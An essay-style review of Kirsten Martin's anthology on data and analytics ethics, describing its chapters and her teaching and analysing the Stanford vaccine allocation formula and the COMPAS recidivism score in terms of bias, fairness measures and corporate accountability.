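# Kirsten Martin's Ethics of Data and Analytics: Concepts and Cases (2022)

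## What the book contains and how it is taught

*Ethics of Data and Analytics: Concepts and Cases* is a teaching anthology about the moral questions that arise when organisations use computer programs to sort people, score them or predict their behaviour. The business ethicist Kirsten Martin edited it, and Auerbach, a Taylor and Francis imprint, published it in May 2022. The book uses "data analytics" for all such programs, from a few hand-written rules to machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from past examples. It has eleven chapters and 55 readings. Twenty-three are journalism. Martin wrote eight: three classroom cases and five essays, most of them excerpts from longer papers.

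Martin earned an engineering degree at the University of Michigan, then an MBA and a doctorate at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business. She chaired a department at George Washington University before moving to Notre Dame, where she was directing the Technology Ethics Center when the book appeared. Since July 2025 she has been dean of the Heinz College of Information Systems and Public Policy, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kirsten Martin Appointed the H. John Heinz III Dean*. Her field explains the book's audience, which she described in Notre Dame's announcement of the book as students who will face questions of data ethics inside a company, where short-term profit conflicts with long-term value and some of the people affected have little say.

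### The eleven chapters

1. *Value-Laden Biases in Data Analytics*: news reports on the Stanford vaccine algorithm, which left out frontline doctors, and on a medical program that favoured white patients over sicker Black ones; then Langdon Winner, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, Gabbrielle Johnson and Martin on how technology comes to favour some people over others.
2. *Ethical Theories and Data Analytics*: reports on language models, chatbots and a facial recognition website; readings in virtue ethics, the ethics of care and critical race theory.
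3. *Privacy, Data, and Shared Responsibility*: Martin's case on location advertising, with reports on letters that a little-known company sends people about their medical conditions and on a false accusation that began with facial recognition; Nissenbaum and Martin on what privacy is, a guide to American privacy law, and a proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues that every data set come with a "datasheet" on its origins and uses.
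4. *Surveillance and Power*: reports on a file of location data from twelve million phones and on a secretive facial recognition company; David Lyon and Julie Cohen on what being watched does to people.
5. *The Purpose of the Corporation and Data Analytics*: race-detection software, face-scanning job interviews and Martin's case on Facebook; R. Edward Freeman, Lynn Stout and Robert Frank on whom a company should serve.
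6. *Fairness and Justice in Data Analytics*: two reports on COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, and one on universities that use race to predict students' success; Robert Nozick, John Rawls and Michael Walzer on just distribution.
7. *Discrimination and Data Analytics*: Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool and the trouble with credit scores; Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst on discrimination law, and Anna Lauren Hoffmann on the limits of thinking in its terms.
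8. *Creating Outcomes and Accuracy in Data Analytics*: a Florida sheriff's office that used school grades and histories of abuse to label children potential criminals; Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky on reliance on metrics, and Martin on designing algorithms.
9. *Gamification, Manipulation, and Data Analytics*: Uber's psychological tricks on its drivers and deepfakes in fashion advertising; essays on game-like incentives, manipulation and social media addiction.
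10. *Transparency and Accountability in Data Analytics*: Houston teachers who sued over a secret evaluation system, and software that watches students for cheating; Daniel Kluttz, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan on contestability, the power to challenge a program's answer.
11. *Ethics, AI, Research, and Corporations*: Martin's case on Google's research division; Richard Rudner's argument that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science, and Martin on who answers for algorithms.

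### How a chapter works

Most chapters present the news first and then the theory, with an introduction by Martin that connects the two. Her introduction to the first chapter of *Ethics of Data and Analytics* opens with two products: a program that tracks the facial expressions of therapy patients, and "AI Jim", the insurer Lemonade's program for handling claims. Martin writes that people habitually blame either the technology or its users or society at large for what such programs do, and she objects that both answers excuse the company that built the program.

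She then turns each reading into a procedure. For Winner, a political theorist, a student first identifies the arrangement of power and authority in a program, then works out whether any version of the technology would need that arrangement or whether particular design choices produced it. Martin applies this to the therapy program. Recording patients shifts power towards the company, because patients cannot see or control what it collects. She adds that some would go further and argue that this kind of surveillance needs an authority to gather and guard the data, in a way that a therapist with a notepad does not.

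Martin also points out disagreements between the readings in the introduction. Friedman and Nissenbaum define bias as unfair, so for them it is always bad, and a system could in principle be free of it. Winner thinks every technology has politics, which can be good or bad. Martin compares the two views and remarks that many people would now doubt that a program could ever be free of bias. She leans towards Winner here, but she still asks students to learn both procedures.

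Three themes run through the collection. Programs are value-laden, because their design favours some outcomes, people or principles over others. Design is critical, and in most of the cases the aim is to find a better one. Data analytics is also about who has power, who keeps it and who ends up at the margin. One of the book's examples, which Notre Dame Stories' *Watching a train wreck* (2023) retells, illustrates all three. Amazon fired a driver by automated email, based on algorithms that tracked his performance, after he had delivered packages around Phoenix for four years. The company knew that such a system would make mistakes, but judged that trusting the algorithms was cheaper than paying people to investigate wrongful firings, as long as it could easily replace the drivers. The design favoured saving money over giving the driver a chance to be heard. Amazon could have had a person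 review each firing, but the ease of replacing drivers made the cheaper design possible.

### The theories in chapter 2

Martin chose the readings in the chapter "Ethical Theories" from three traditions other than Immanuel Kant's ethics of duty and John Stuart Mill's ethics of the greatest happiness. The chapter has no excerpt from either philosopher, though readers would expect both from its title, so a course that wants their own words must add them.

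Shannon Vallor's *Technology and the Virtues* belongs to the Aristotelian tradition. Virtue ethicists ask what kind of character a practice builds in the people who live with it. One of the chapter's news reports is about a facial recognition website that, according to the headline, can turn anyone "into a cop—or a stalker". On Vallor's approach, the habits such a tool would encourage in its users matter as much as any single search.

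Carolina Villegas-Galaviz writes on the ethics of care, which starts from the fact that people depend on one another. She works with four categories: interdependent relationships, context and circumstances, vulnerability, and voice, meaning what the other person has to say. She rejects the common reading of care as pity or favouritism. She criticises moral distance, the way a program can separate those who make a decision from those who bear its consequences. The Phoenix driver's email is a clear example.

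Critical race theory, which began in American law schools, treats racism as part of how institutions normally operate, not only as individual malice. Sonja Martin Poole, Sonya Grier and their co-authors apply it to the study of markets.

All three traditions begin with particular people and their relations to one another, whereas Kant begins with a rule for everybody and Mill with total welfare. The book does include ideas related to Kant's and Mill's. Its first theme includes consequences, principles and rights, and chapter 6 covers Rawls, whose theory owes a good deal to Kant. Still, the selection favors the three traditions, which matters when judging whether the book ranks its theories.

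### The course at Notre Dame

The book includes suggestions for instructors, and Martin's own course shows how she teaches the material. Her undated syllabus, *ITAO 40510 Ethics of Data Analytics*, lists no textbook but assigns many of the book's readings. These shared readings come from nine of the eleven chapters and leave out chapter 2's theories and the material on gamification and manipulation. The course also gives more room to opposing views than the anthology does. Students read Milton Friedman's argument that a company's responsibility is to increase its profits, and a *Harvard Business Review* article by Alex Miller that recommends algorithms as a cure for biased decisions. Neither is among the book's 55 readings, although Martin discusses Miller in her first introduction.

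Each class pairs a case with a theory. Before class, every student submits one question to ask about any future analytics project, with a sentence or two of explanation. Each submission is marked 0, 1 or 2, and only the ten best marks count. The aim is to turn a case from the news into a question that a manager could use on the next project.

Students also write two memos, each one or two pages long and due before the class discusses the case. Theory counts for 80% of the grade and structure for 20%. Full marks on theory require "all of the theory correctly applied". The prompts are often about more than how to fix a design. One asks whether a company should even develop software said to identify ethnicity, and another asks whether schools should give the police indicators of which students might become criminals.

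For the final report, worth 30% of the course, students write five or six pages on a case that the class has not covered, much like a small chapter of the anthology. The first part must read like a newspaper article, with no ethical analysis. The student then applies at least two concepts from the course, which counts for 60% of the report's grade. The student also proposes an alternative, such as different training data or a different form of oversight, and links the analysis to four examples from class.

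It is hard to tell how much the book is used or discussed outside Martin's own courses. FutureX's *Ethics of Technology* is an online course by Martin, with nearly the same description as her Notre Dame course. The objectives in the University of Wisconsin's *Course Syllabus for DS 770* are also close to hers, down to "constructive conversations" about ethical dilemmas, but the public syllabus lists no book, so the similarity is not evidence that Wisconsin adopted hers. A search found no scholarly reviews of the anthology.

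### Many theories and no ranking

The publisher's description of Martin's book calls its approach "skeptical, ironic" and pairs this with "solidarity with others". It presents several ethical approaches as ways to begin examining a problem and gives none of them priority. Philosophers will recognise the pairing of irony and solidarity from Richard Rorty's *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989). Rorty, an American pragmatist, used "ironist" for someone who keeps doubting the basic words she uses to justify her life and does not think they are closer to reality than other people's. He thought solidarity grew as people learned to notice the pain and humiliation of strangers, not from a theory, and that novels and journalism did more for it than philosophy.

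The book's description does not mention Rorty, so his influence is an inference, but Martin's work with R. Edward Freeman supports it. Her faculty profile at Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business lists papers they wrote together from 2003 on, and *The Promise of Pragmatism*, by Pouryousefi and Freeman, treats Rorty as a source of insight for business ethics. The layout of the chapters also fits, since a reporter's account of somebody's trouble usually comes before the philosophers.

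An obvious objection is that a student with a dozen theories and no ranking of them can justify anything. Martin's syllabus gives this objection some support. She introduces Nozick as the source of an argument that owners may give their goods to whomever they like, and Rawls as the source of an argument against systems that reinforce existing inequalities. For the class on cheating-detection software, titled "The Everything Goes Wrong Case", students write a memo explaining why the students in the case are upset, using "any theory from the class". They start with the verdict and look for a theory to fit it. The memo rubric gives no credit for explaining why they preferred that theory to its rivals.

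Martin's best reply is that a whole theory is much harder to fit to a preferred conclusion than a slogan taken from it. Nozick requires owners to acquire goods without coercion or fraud and to pass them on in the same way, so an executive who cites him to defend a product made from deceptively gathered data has picked a theory under which the product may be unjust. This is why the demand for "all of the theory" matters. The final report's minimum of two concepts and the participation rubric, which gives credit for voicing an alternative view, also help, although a student could choose two theories that agree. Irony in Rorty's sense helps too. Müller (2025), in *Rortyan Irony as Civic Virtue in Our Myside Society*, interprets it as open-mindedness about one's own fallibility together with a readiness for conversation. Someone who picks a theory because it suits them has stopped questioning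 their own view, which irony requires them to do.

That deals with careless and cynical uses, but not with two theories that conflict after a student has applied both properly. Martin asks her class what Walzer, Rawls and Nozick would each think of Amazon's recruiting tool, which showed bias against women. A follower of Nozick can answer that the jobs are Amazon's to give, while a follower of Rawls will ask whether the jobs were open to everyone and how the arrangement affects the least fortunate, and no third theory in the book has the authority to decide between them.

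Instead of ranking ethical theories, the book emphasizes solidarity by directing readers to look at whom a program pushes to the margin. According to its description, the ethical frameworks lean towards critical theories, which question power structures and "seek to emancipate the marginalized". This is a substantive moral commitment that a reader convinced by Nozick need not share. The claim to rank no theory is therefore only partly right, because the book's choice of readings and the order in which it directs attention favour some answers to the Amazon question over others. Rorty was in the same position and accepted it. He held that cruelty is the worst thing people do, and denied that any argument could establish this without assuming it.

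## The Stanford vaccine algorithm: how a program carries values

In December 2020 Stanford's hospital used a formula to decide which employees would get its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. Only seven of its roughly 1,300 residents and fellows made the list. Many residents and fellows, who are doctors still in training, were treating COVID-19 patients every day, while some senior doctors ahead of them had been seeing patients by video from home. Martin opens the book with Eileen Guo and Karen Hao's *MIT Technology Review* report on the episode.

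On 18 December residents turned the hospital's planned photo opportunity into a protest. Tim Morrison, who directed the ambulatory care team, told them that "our algorithm…clearly didn't work", according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020). Martin spends much of her first chapter explaining what is wrong with that statement.

### How the formula ranked people

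Each employee had a score between 0 and 3.48, and those with higher scores got the vaccine first. Employees over 65 or under 25 earned points for age. They also earned points for their job, based on how common COVID-19 was in their role and department, the share of tests there that came back positive, and the share of all the hospital's tests that came from that role. The remaining points came from guidelines by California's health department.

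Hospital staff wrote these rules by hand, without machine learning. Hao said in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* that the formula was not very complex, and that researchers had argued over whether it counted as an algorithm. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, files the case under machine learning, although it describes the formula as rules-based.

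ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* quotes an email in which a chief resident gave two reasons for the residents' low scores. Residents rotate between units, so they had no assigned "location" to enter into the calculation, and they were young. In its fullest explanation, the hospital mentioned only age. Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department, wrote that most residents and fellows fell within the first 10,000 doses, but that leaders had not recognised that almost none would fall within the first 5,000. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) reports her statement alongside one from Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, who said the mistake was that lists meant for review went out as final.

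The residents' council, however, wrote that leaders had found the error on the Tuesday, three days before the first injections, and had decided not to revise the list. Sehgal declined to comment on whether they knew. If the council was right, a bad formula explains only part of what happened, because managers had seen its output and had time to overrule it. After the protest, they quickly overruled it and asked department heads to name the people at highest risk. By the following Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows had received a first dose.

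### Who gets the blame

Martin begins with how people talk about algorithms. People usually hold whoever acted responsible, so it matters who or what is the subject of the sentence. When a manager announces that the algorithm failed, or a journalist writes that "the algorithm decided", they present the program as the one who acted. Martin takes such sentences as a sign of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and causes what follows. Its stronger adherents think that the market selects the best technology, and some computer scientists conclude that ethical evaluation would only hold development back. This view leads easily to the technological imperative, the idea that a technology's spread is inevitable and outside society's control.

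Social determinists hold the opposite view, that technology is neutral and its effects come from society, users or data. In data analytics, they tend to say that somebody used a good program badly, or that "it's just the data".

Martin objects that both views excuse the company. If a program is neutral, its developers did nothing morally important in building it, and if it follows its own logic, they could not have built it differently. She proposes instead that people control how a technology is designed, and that their choices give it values that continue to have effects once it is in use. She draws on the computer ethicist Deborah Johnson, who agrees that computers matter morally but denies that they are independent moral agents, so society remains responsible for the machines it designs and sells.

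This argument works well against the slogans but less well against a careful social determinist. Martin describes social determinists as pointing to the many ways people created a technology, and those people include its developers. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, are a good example. They compare blaming the formula to blaming a hammer for missing the nail, which sounds like a claim that tools are neutral, yet they go on to hold the people who wrote the instructions responsible. Social determinism would excuse designers only if it excluded them from "society". Martin is right, though, that the hammer is a poor comparison, because the only thing Stanford's formula produced was a ranking of employees, and a hammer has no such ranking built into it.

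Finding the source of a bias also does not settle who is responsible for it. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper on algorithmic bias, separates the two questions and finds that bias can enter through data gathering, algorithm design or model building. The distinction makes little practical difference at Stanford, since the hospital kept the records, wrote the formula and used the result. It matters more when one company sells a program and another supplies the data, because each can blame the other.

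### Winner, Friedman and Nissenbaum, and Johnson

The readings in the chapter explain how values get into a design. Langdon Winner's "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) gives the tomato harvester as an example of a technology that arranges power. The machine was so large and expensive that only growers with a lot of capital could use it, and smaller farmers went out of business. Scientific research, invention and corporate profit reinforced one another, and the machine suited those who already had money, though nobody had plotted against the smaller farmers.

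Winner's approach directs attention to who set the weights at Stanford. Angela Primbas, a resident, told The Stanford Daily that residents, senior physicians, programme directors and department chairs had no part in the decision, and that residents did not know how administrators were making it. Winner would then ask whether the technology needed that arrangement. It plainly did not, because although somebody has to choose a scoring formula's weights, they do not have to do so in private. Within days the hospital had brought chief residents into its meetings and set up a public dashboard of its progress.

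Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996) focuses more narrowly on bias, which they define as both systematic and unfair, so a random glitch does not count. They sort biases by origin. A preexisting bias comes from institutions and attitudes that predate the system. A technical bias comes from the limits of the tools or from the way designers turn human affairs into something a computer can process. An emergent bias appears only in use, when the people or circumstances differ from those the designers had in mind.

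In the first class of her course, Martin asks students what type of bias they see in the Stanford formula. It contains all three types, though some of its features are hard to classify.

The missing "location" is the clearest technical bias. Somebody had to decide how to score an empty field. If the residents' account is correct, it earned zero points, as though a doctor who works on several wards were exposed on none of them. Each role's share of the hospital's tests is similarly flawed, because it depends on testing policy as well as on danger. BigDATAwire also noticed that prevalence and the percentage of positive tests look oddly alike. If they measure nearly the same thing, the formula counted it twice.

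The empty field probably also reflects a preexisting bias. A staff record that assigns each person to one unit works well for permanent employees but poorly for trainees, who move between units and are also the lowest-ranking doctors in the hospital. This is an inference from how residents work, since the hospital never explained how the field came about.

The size of the vaccine delivery is a better example of emergent bias than the gap between clinicians' jobs on paper and their jobs during the pandemic. By Leonard's account, the same ranking would have reached most residents with 10,000 doses, but it excluded nearly all of them with 5,000. Ross and Brodwin illustrate the gap in jobs with a 68-year-old clinician whose age and normal duties both suggested high risk, but who was seeing every patient remotely. The pandemic was ten months old by then, so the designers could have foreseen this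 change.

Age does not fit neatly into any of Friedman and Nissenbaum's three categories of bias. The hospital included it deliberately, because older people were far more likely to die of COVID-19. A formula meant to prevent deaths should give age a lot of weight, while one meant to prevent infections should favour people who spend their days with infected patients. According to Ross and Brodwin, Stanford's formula seems to have prioritised preventing deaths. That was a bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense only if it was unfair, and the categories are no help in judging that. It was arguably unfair here, because age adds little to the danger for someone who never meets a patient.

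The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that choices of this kind are unavoidable. She begins *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* with two features of any program that learns from examples. First, many rules fit the same past data, so the evidence never singles out one of them. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Second, any rule will sometimes be wrong, so somebody has to decide which errors are worth risking. Philosophers call this inductive risk. People who hope for value-free programs usually admit that values affect the data that go in and the decisions that come out. Johnson replies that the design choices in between also depend on values.

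Her argument is about machine learning, which Stanford's formula didn't use, but her point about errors still applies. Sehgal made the same point in the hospital's defence when he wrote that weighting severe illness would push younger workers down the list, whereas weighting direct care of COVID-19 patients would push down a different group, "perhaps at the expense of other equity goals". However much data the hospital had on infections, it could not have used them to determine which group should wait.

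Friedman and Nissenbaum think a system could be free of bias. Martin presents this as a real disagreement with Johnson and Winner, but much of it comes from how they define bias. Friedman and Nissenbaum can accept Johnson's point that every formula favours somebody, and Winner's that every formula distributes power, and still call a formula unbiased when what it favours is fair. The remaining dispute is whether any design could be fair to everyone affected. The Stanford case gives some reason for doubt, because the doses could protect the old or the exposed first but not both.

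### The false veil

Martin's own essay in the chapter is subtitled "How Companies Hide behind the False Veil of the Technological Imperative". According to a summary by the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center (ND TEC), she argues that admitting the biases in a design lets us identify the responsibility of the corporations behind it. Companies create the veil by judging programs on their efficiency and treating them as too complicated for anyone to examine.

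The Amazon driver from the previous section, Stephen Normandin, shows what is wrong with the first habit. Normandin, a 63-year-old Army veteran, told Bloomberg that the company had punished him for things beyond his control, such as locked apartment complexes where he could not deliver. Even the Bloomberg report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Fired by Bot at Amazon*, says that the algorithms had "decided" he was not doing his job properly and that a machine had fired him. That wording hides the managers who chose to accept wrongful firings. An efficiency measure also hides them, since it counts what a firing costs the company but not the harm to the driver.

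In *Designing Ethical Algorithms*, Martin (2019) argues that developers who make a program hard to understand may be taking on accountability for its role in the decision instead of escaping it. Stanford's formula suggests that a company can try to avoid accountability even when its program is simple. The rules fitted on one slide, and the residents didn't understand them only because nobody had shown them the slide.

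In *Business and the Ethical Implications of Technology*, Martin, Shilton and Smith (2019) give two reasons why companies should carry this responsibility, rather than regulators or the public. Outside oversight of new digital technology was still weak, and companies make most of the design choices. They accept that the first reason may not last. The second does not depend on the state of the law, and it is the one that matters for the false veil. Engineers who ignore the values in a design still choose between them, but without much thought.

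### Is a flawed program better than a person?

Alex Miller's "Want Less-Biased Decisions? Use Algorithms" (2018), which Martin assigns to the same class as the Stanford case, defends the use of programs. Miller argues that people are poor and prejudiced decision-makers, so the fair test of a program is whether it does better than the people it would replace, which even a biased program can do.

Martin concedes the point about people. She objects to moving from the claim that a well-designed program can be an improvement to the assumption that programs always are. That is a fair criticism of a manager who buys a hiring tool because "algorithms are less biased", but it does not undermine the comparison itself, which Miller can make one program at a time.

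San Francisco hospitals offer a rough comparison with Stanford. UCSF Medical Center brought together doctors, administrators and ethics experts, who put everybody working in COVID-19 units and emergency rooms, including cleaners, into one priority group. Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* reports that just over half of the first 896 employees vaccinated there were nurses and residents. The health system Kaiser Permanente also relied on its experts and never considered an algorithm. People clearly did better than the formula here. But UCSF's committee had also produced a rule, and at least one surgeon there got her appointment by lottery. UCSF's rule differed from Stanford's because anyone could see in advance whom it would cover. Human judgement was not reliably fair either once Stanford turned to it. One doctor recalled that on the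 evening of the protest, vaccination became first come, first served until the doses ran out.

Miller's case is stronger when it comes to correcting bias. The chapter's other news report describes a medical program that used patients' past spending to measure how sick they were. Black patients tended to spend less than equally sick white patients, so the program rated them as healthier. Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues, who studied the program, could measure the bias and estimate that removing it would raise the proportion of Black patients getting the extra care they needed from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doing the same for the private judgements of several hundred doctors would be much harder.

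Stanford could have checked its formula just as easily. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that the hospital only had to email staff to ask for their job, age and level of training, then see who ranked highest. A program's errors are easier to find than a person's, but only if somebody looks for them, and the company that runs the program decides whether anybody does. So even if Miller is right about which method makes fewer mistakes, that doesn't weaken Martin's claim about who must answer for them. Obermeyer, whose research shows how well a program's bias can be corrected, said of Stanford, "No one should hide behind 'an error in the algorithm'".

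## The COMPAS risk score: fairness, mistakes and accountability

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant or prisoner is to commit another crime. American courts use it in decisions about bail and sentencing. Its developer, Northpointe, now called equivant, keeps the calculation secret. Defendants cannot check it by looking at who ranks highest, as Stanford could have done to find the fault in its vaccine formula. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the 2016 news report that Martin assigns as the case, the scores are based on 137 questions, which are answered by defendants or from their criminal records. The company told the reporters that education and employment affect the result, but did not say how much.

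### Two measures of fairness

Since the reporters could not examine the formula, they compared its predictions with what people went on to do. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The sheriff of Broward County, Florida, released the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial and matched them to court and jail records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated 5 and above, which the company labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. These are the results for the 7,214 people with enough records:

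| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend (false positives) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who did reoffend (false negatives) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the false positives and false negatives that the score was biased against Black defendants. The developer, equivant, relies on the last row. It argues in its *Response to ProPublica* that flagged defendants in both groups reoffend at about the same rate, which it calls predictive parity, and that ProPublica's error rates don't account for how often each group reoffends. In ProPublica's tables, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

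Those two percentages are probably too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had kept too many reoffenders in their two-year data. The mistake inflates the reoffending rates and the figures in the last row of the table but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates that started the argument.

Both sides can be right. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 500 reoffend in Group A and 300 in Group B. In each group, the score flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In Group A it flags 500 people, 300 of them correctly, so it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend, or 40%. In Group B it flags 300 people, 180 of them correctly, so it wrongly flags 120 of the 700 who do not reoffend, or 17%. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people who do not reoffend are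 more than twice as likely to be flagged in Group A.

The general relation is:

false positive rate = c × (1 − p)/p × r/(1 − r)

Here c is the share of reoffenders caught, p is the share of flags that are right, and r is the share of the group that reoffends. If c and p are the same for both groups but r differs, the false positive rates must differ. A court could insist on a 17% false positive rate in Group A as well, but if flags still had to be right 60% of the time, the score could catch only about 129 of Group A's 500 reoffenders. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, confirms that no score can satisfy both standards except in highly unusual cases, such as when the groups have the same reoffending rate.

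The arithmetic does not clear COMPAS, however, because it takes the reoffending rates as given, and those rates are based on arrests. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, part of the difference between the groups comes from policing, and a flag that looks equally reliable for both is less reliable for Black defendants. The developer's defence therefore depends on how well arrests measure reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust studies of missed court dates more because those depend less on how heavily an area is policed.

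### Rawls, Nozick and Walzer on COMPAS

Martin asks her students whether it is fair to use COMPAS for sentencing or parole, and gives them three theories of justice to answer with.

Rawls proposes designing a system from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who you will be in it. Someone who might turn out to be a harmless member of Group A has good reason to object to the 40%. But that person might also turn out to be a victim of crime, or a defendant whom a judge would have jailed without any score. Rawls also asks whether the system is good for the least fortunate. Answering that requires comparing it with courts that have no score, as Miller's defence of algorithms does. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report mixed evidence. A simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found that a machine-learning program could have cut jailing by up to 41.9% while reducing racial disparities. But the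 Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a simpler score that many courts use before trial, recommended unnecessarily harsh bail more often than judges working alone. A follower of Rawls could therefore accept one program and reject another.

Nozick's theory fits COMPAS poorly because his argument that owners may give their goods to whomever they like does not apply to a defendant's freedom, which is not the court's property. His questions about coercion and fraud are more useful, since a court that jails someone for a predicted crime is coercing a person who has not committed it. Nozick discussed such preventive restraint in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and thought that the public might owe compensation to the people it restrained, which would include defendants jailed because of a false positive.

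Walzer's theory gives the clearest objection. He divides social life into spheres, such as education, work and punishment, each with its own proper reasons for giving people things, and argues that success or failure in one should not decide what happens to a person in another. COMPAS counts schooling and employment, so someone who did badly in those spheres may also lose their freedom for longer. Walzer's objection applies even if unemployment predicts reoffending, because it concerns the reason for the longer sentence, not the accuracy of the prediction. It also depends on how the score is used, since unemployment is a good reason to offer a prisoner job training but a bad reason to lengthen the sentence.

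American employment and housing law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral, such as a school's requirement that applicants be six feet tall, adversely affects a protected group without justification. Risk scores generally leave out race, so ProPublica's complaint resembles a claim of disparate impact, although those laws do not cover sentencing.

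### Martin's account of mistakes

In "Designing Ethical Algorithms", Martin starts from the fact that every way of making decisions produces mistakes. A mistake may be unintentional, but a company chooses whether anyone can find and fix it, and she holds that leaving mistakes ungoverned is unethical. False positives and false negatives put a person in the wrong category. A process mistake is a flaw in how the decision was made, whatever the result. Her example for the courts is counting the criminal history of a defendant's father, which would be wrong even if the prediction came true, an objection close to Walzer's.

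Secrecy makes process mistakes hard to notice. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, a study that tried to reconstruct parts of the COMPAS formula from public data, suggests that scores may often be miscomputed. Such an error can add years to a defendant's time in prison. The study also disputes some of ProPublica's claims about what the formula contains, and because the formula is secret, neither side can settle the dispute by inspecting it.

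Martin divides governing mistakes into identifying, judging and correcting them. How bad a mistake is depends on the setting. Doctors would rather raise a false alarm than miss a cancer, whereas criminal courts would rather let a guilty person go than convict an innocent one. Wrongly flagging 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend looks very bad by the courts' standard, but that standard is about convictions, and people disagree about how far it extends to bail or parole. Whoever sets the cutoff between "low" and "medium" risk takes a side in that disagreement.

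Identifying mistakes is harder for courts than Martin suggests. She points out that employers rarely learn what became of a good applicant they rejected. Courts have a worse version of this problem, because a person in jail cannot show that they would have stayed out of trouble. Records show which released people reoffended but not which people were jailed unnecessarily, and courts are supposed to mind unnecessary jailing most. Correcting mistakes matters even more when a program is trained on its own results, because an uncorrected error becomes part of the data for the next version.

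Martin proposes two features that would help. Social embeddedness lets users compare an answer with similar decisions. A judge might compare a defendant's score with those of others who committed the same crime, or change an input to see how the score changes. Reflection lets users go back, question the answer and correct it. Martin cites Rorty for both ideas, and in particular for treating no decision as final. These citations are firmer evidence of his influence on her than the anthology's description.

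A program with neither feature is a black box, and Martin assigns its developer most of the responsibility for its mistakes. If a program has both, users can see that it is fallible and correct it, so the responsibility shifts to them. Having only one feature is of little use, because users either cannot recognise a mistake or cannot correct it.

Martin's threshold model plots an algorithm's role in a decision against the decision's importance in society. The more important the decision, the smaller the role should be. In one of her examples, the Red Cross refused Catherine Taylor a job because a background-checking program had confused her with someone else. The same error later kept her out of federal housing until an official questioned the match. The program had not changed, but the official had taken over part of its role. Martin thinks COMPAS had too large a role for a decision as important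 as sentencing.

This is a better test than asking whether a human formally makes the decision. A judge signs every sentence that COMPAS influences, but a judge who cannot see why a score is high has little basis for correcting it. InternetUA's *ШІ вирішуватиме, у яких умовах тримати ув’язнених* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that retells a ProPublica investigation, describes an extreme case in Louisiana. A program rated a blind 70-year-old prisoner in a wheelchair, with no disciplinary violations, a moderate risk, and the rating automatically made him ineligible for parole. The harm came from the rule that tied parole to the score, so making the program easier to understand would have made little difference.

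States are still finding new uses for such scores. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that Michigan planned to start testing a system on 1 December 2026 that predicts which prisoners will be violent. The resulting security level affects how freely prisoners can move and what training they can take. Officials expect predictions to be about 30% more accurate but did not explain how they got that figure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that risk scores now in use generally rely on older statistical methods, and they could identify only one machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. When people cannot understand such formulas, it is because the formulas are secret, as at Stanford, rather than because they are complex.

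### Why developers should answer for mistakes

Martin gives three reasons for holding developers responsible. First, only they can build in a way to find a program's mistakes, and she compares this to a doctor's duty to give aid. Second, developers join a community when they sell to it. Courts owe defendants due process, so a company that will not make its program understandable should not sell to courts. Third, she argues from what it means to be a computer scientist. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgments because of inductive risk, the need to choose between errors, which Gabbrielle Johnson also finds in programs. Martin extends Rudner's point to developers, whose job includes deciding how people will govern a program's mistakes.

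The argument from community is the strongest of these for COMPAS. Developers are not quite in a unique position, because a court can refuse to buy a secret program or demand changes in the contract. Rudner shows that somebody has to weigh the mistakes, but not that it should be the developer. A legislature might have a better claim to decide how many harmless people a state may jail to prevent one crime. The argument from community avoids both problems, because under it the company only has to respect rules that the courts already have. It does not apply to a state agency that builds its own score, but such an agency already has duties of due process.

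Martin (2017) also argues, in *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms*, that a designer who prevents people from taking responsibility for a decision should be accountable for the algorithm's ethical implications in use. She holds companies responsible for both the values in the algorithm and how they divide the work between the algorithm and people.

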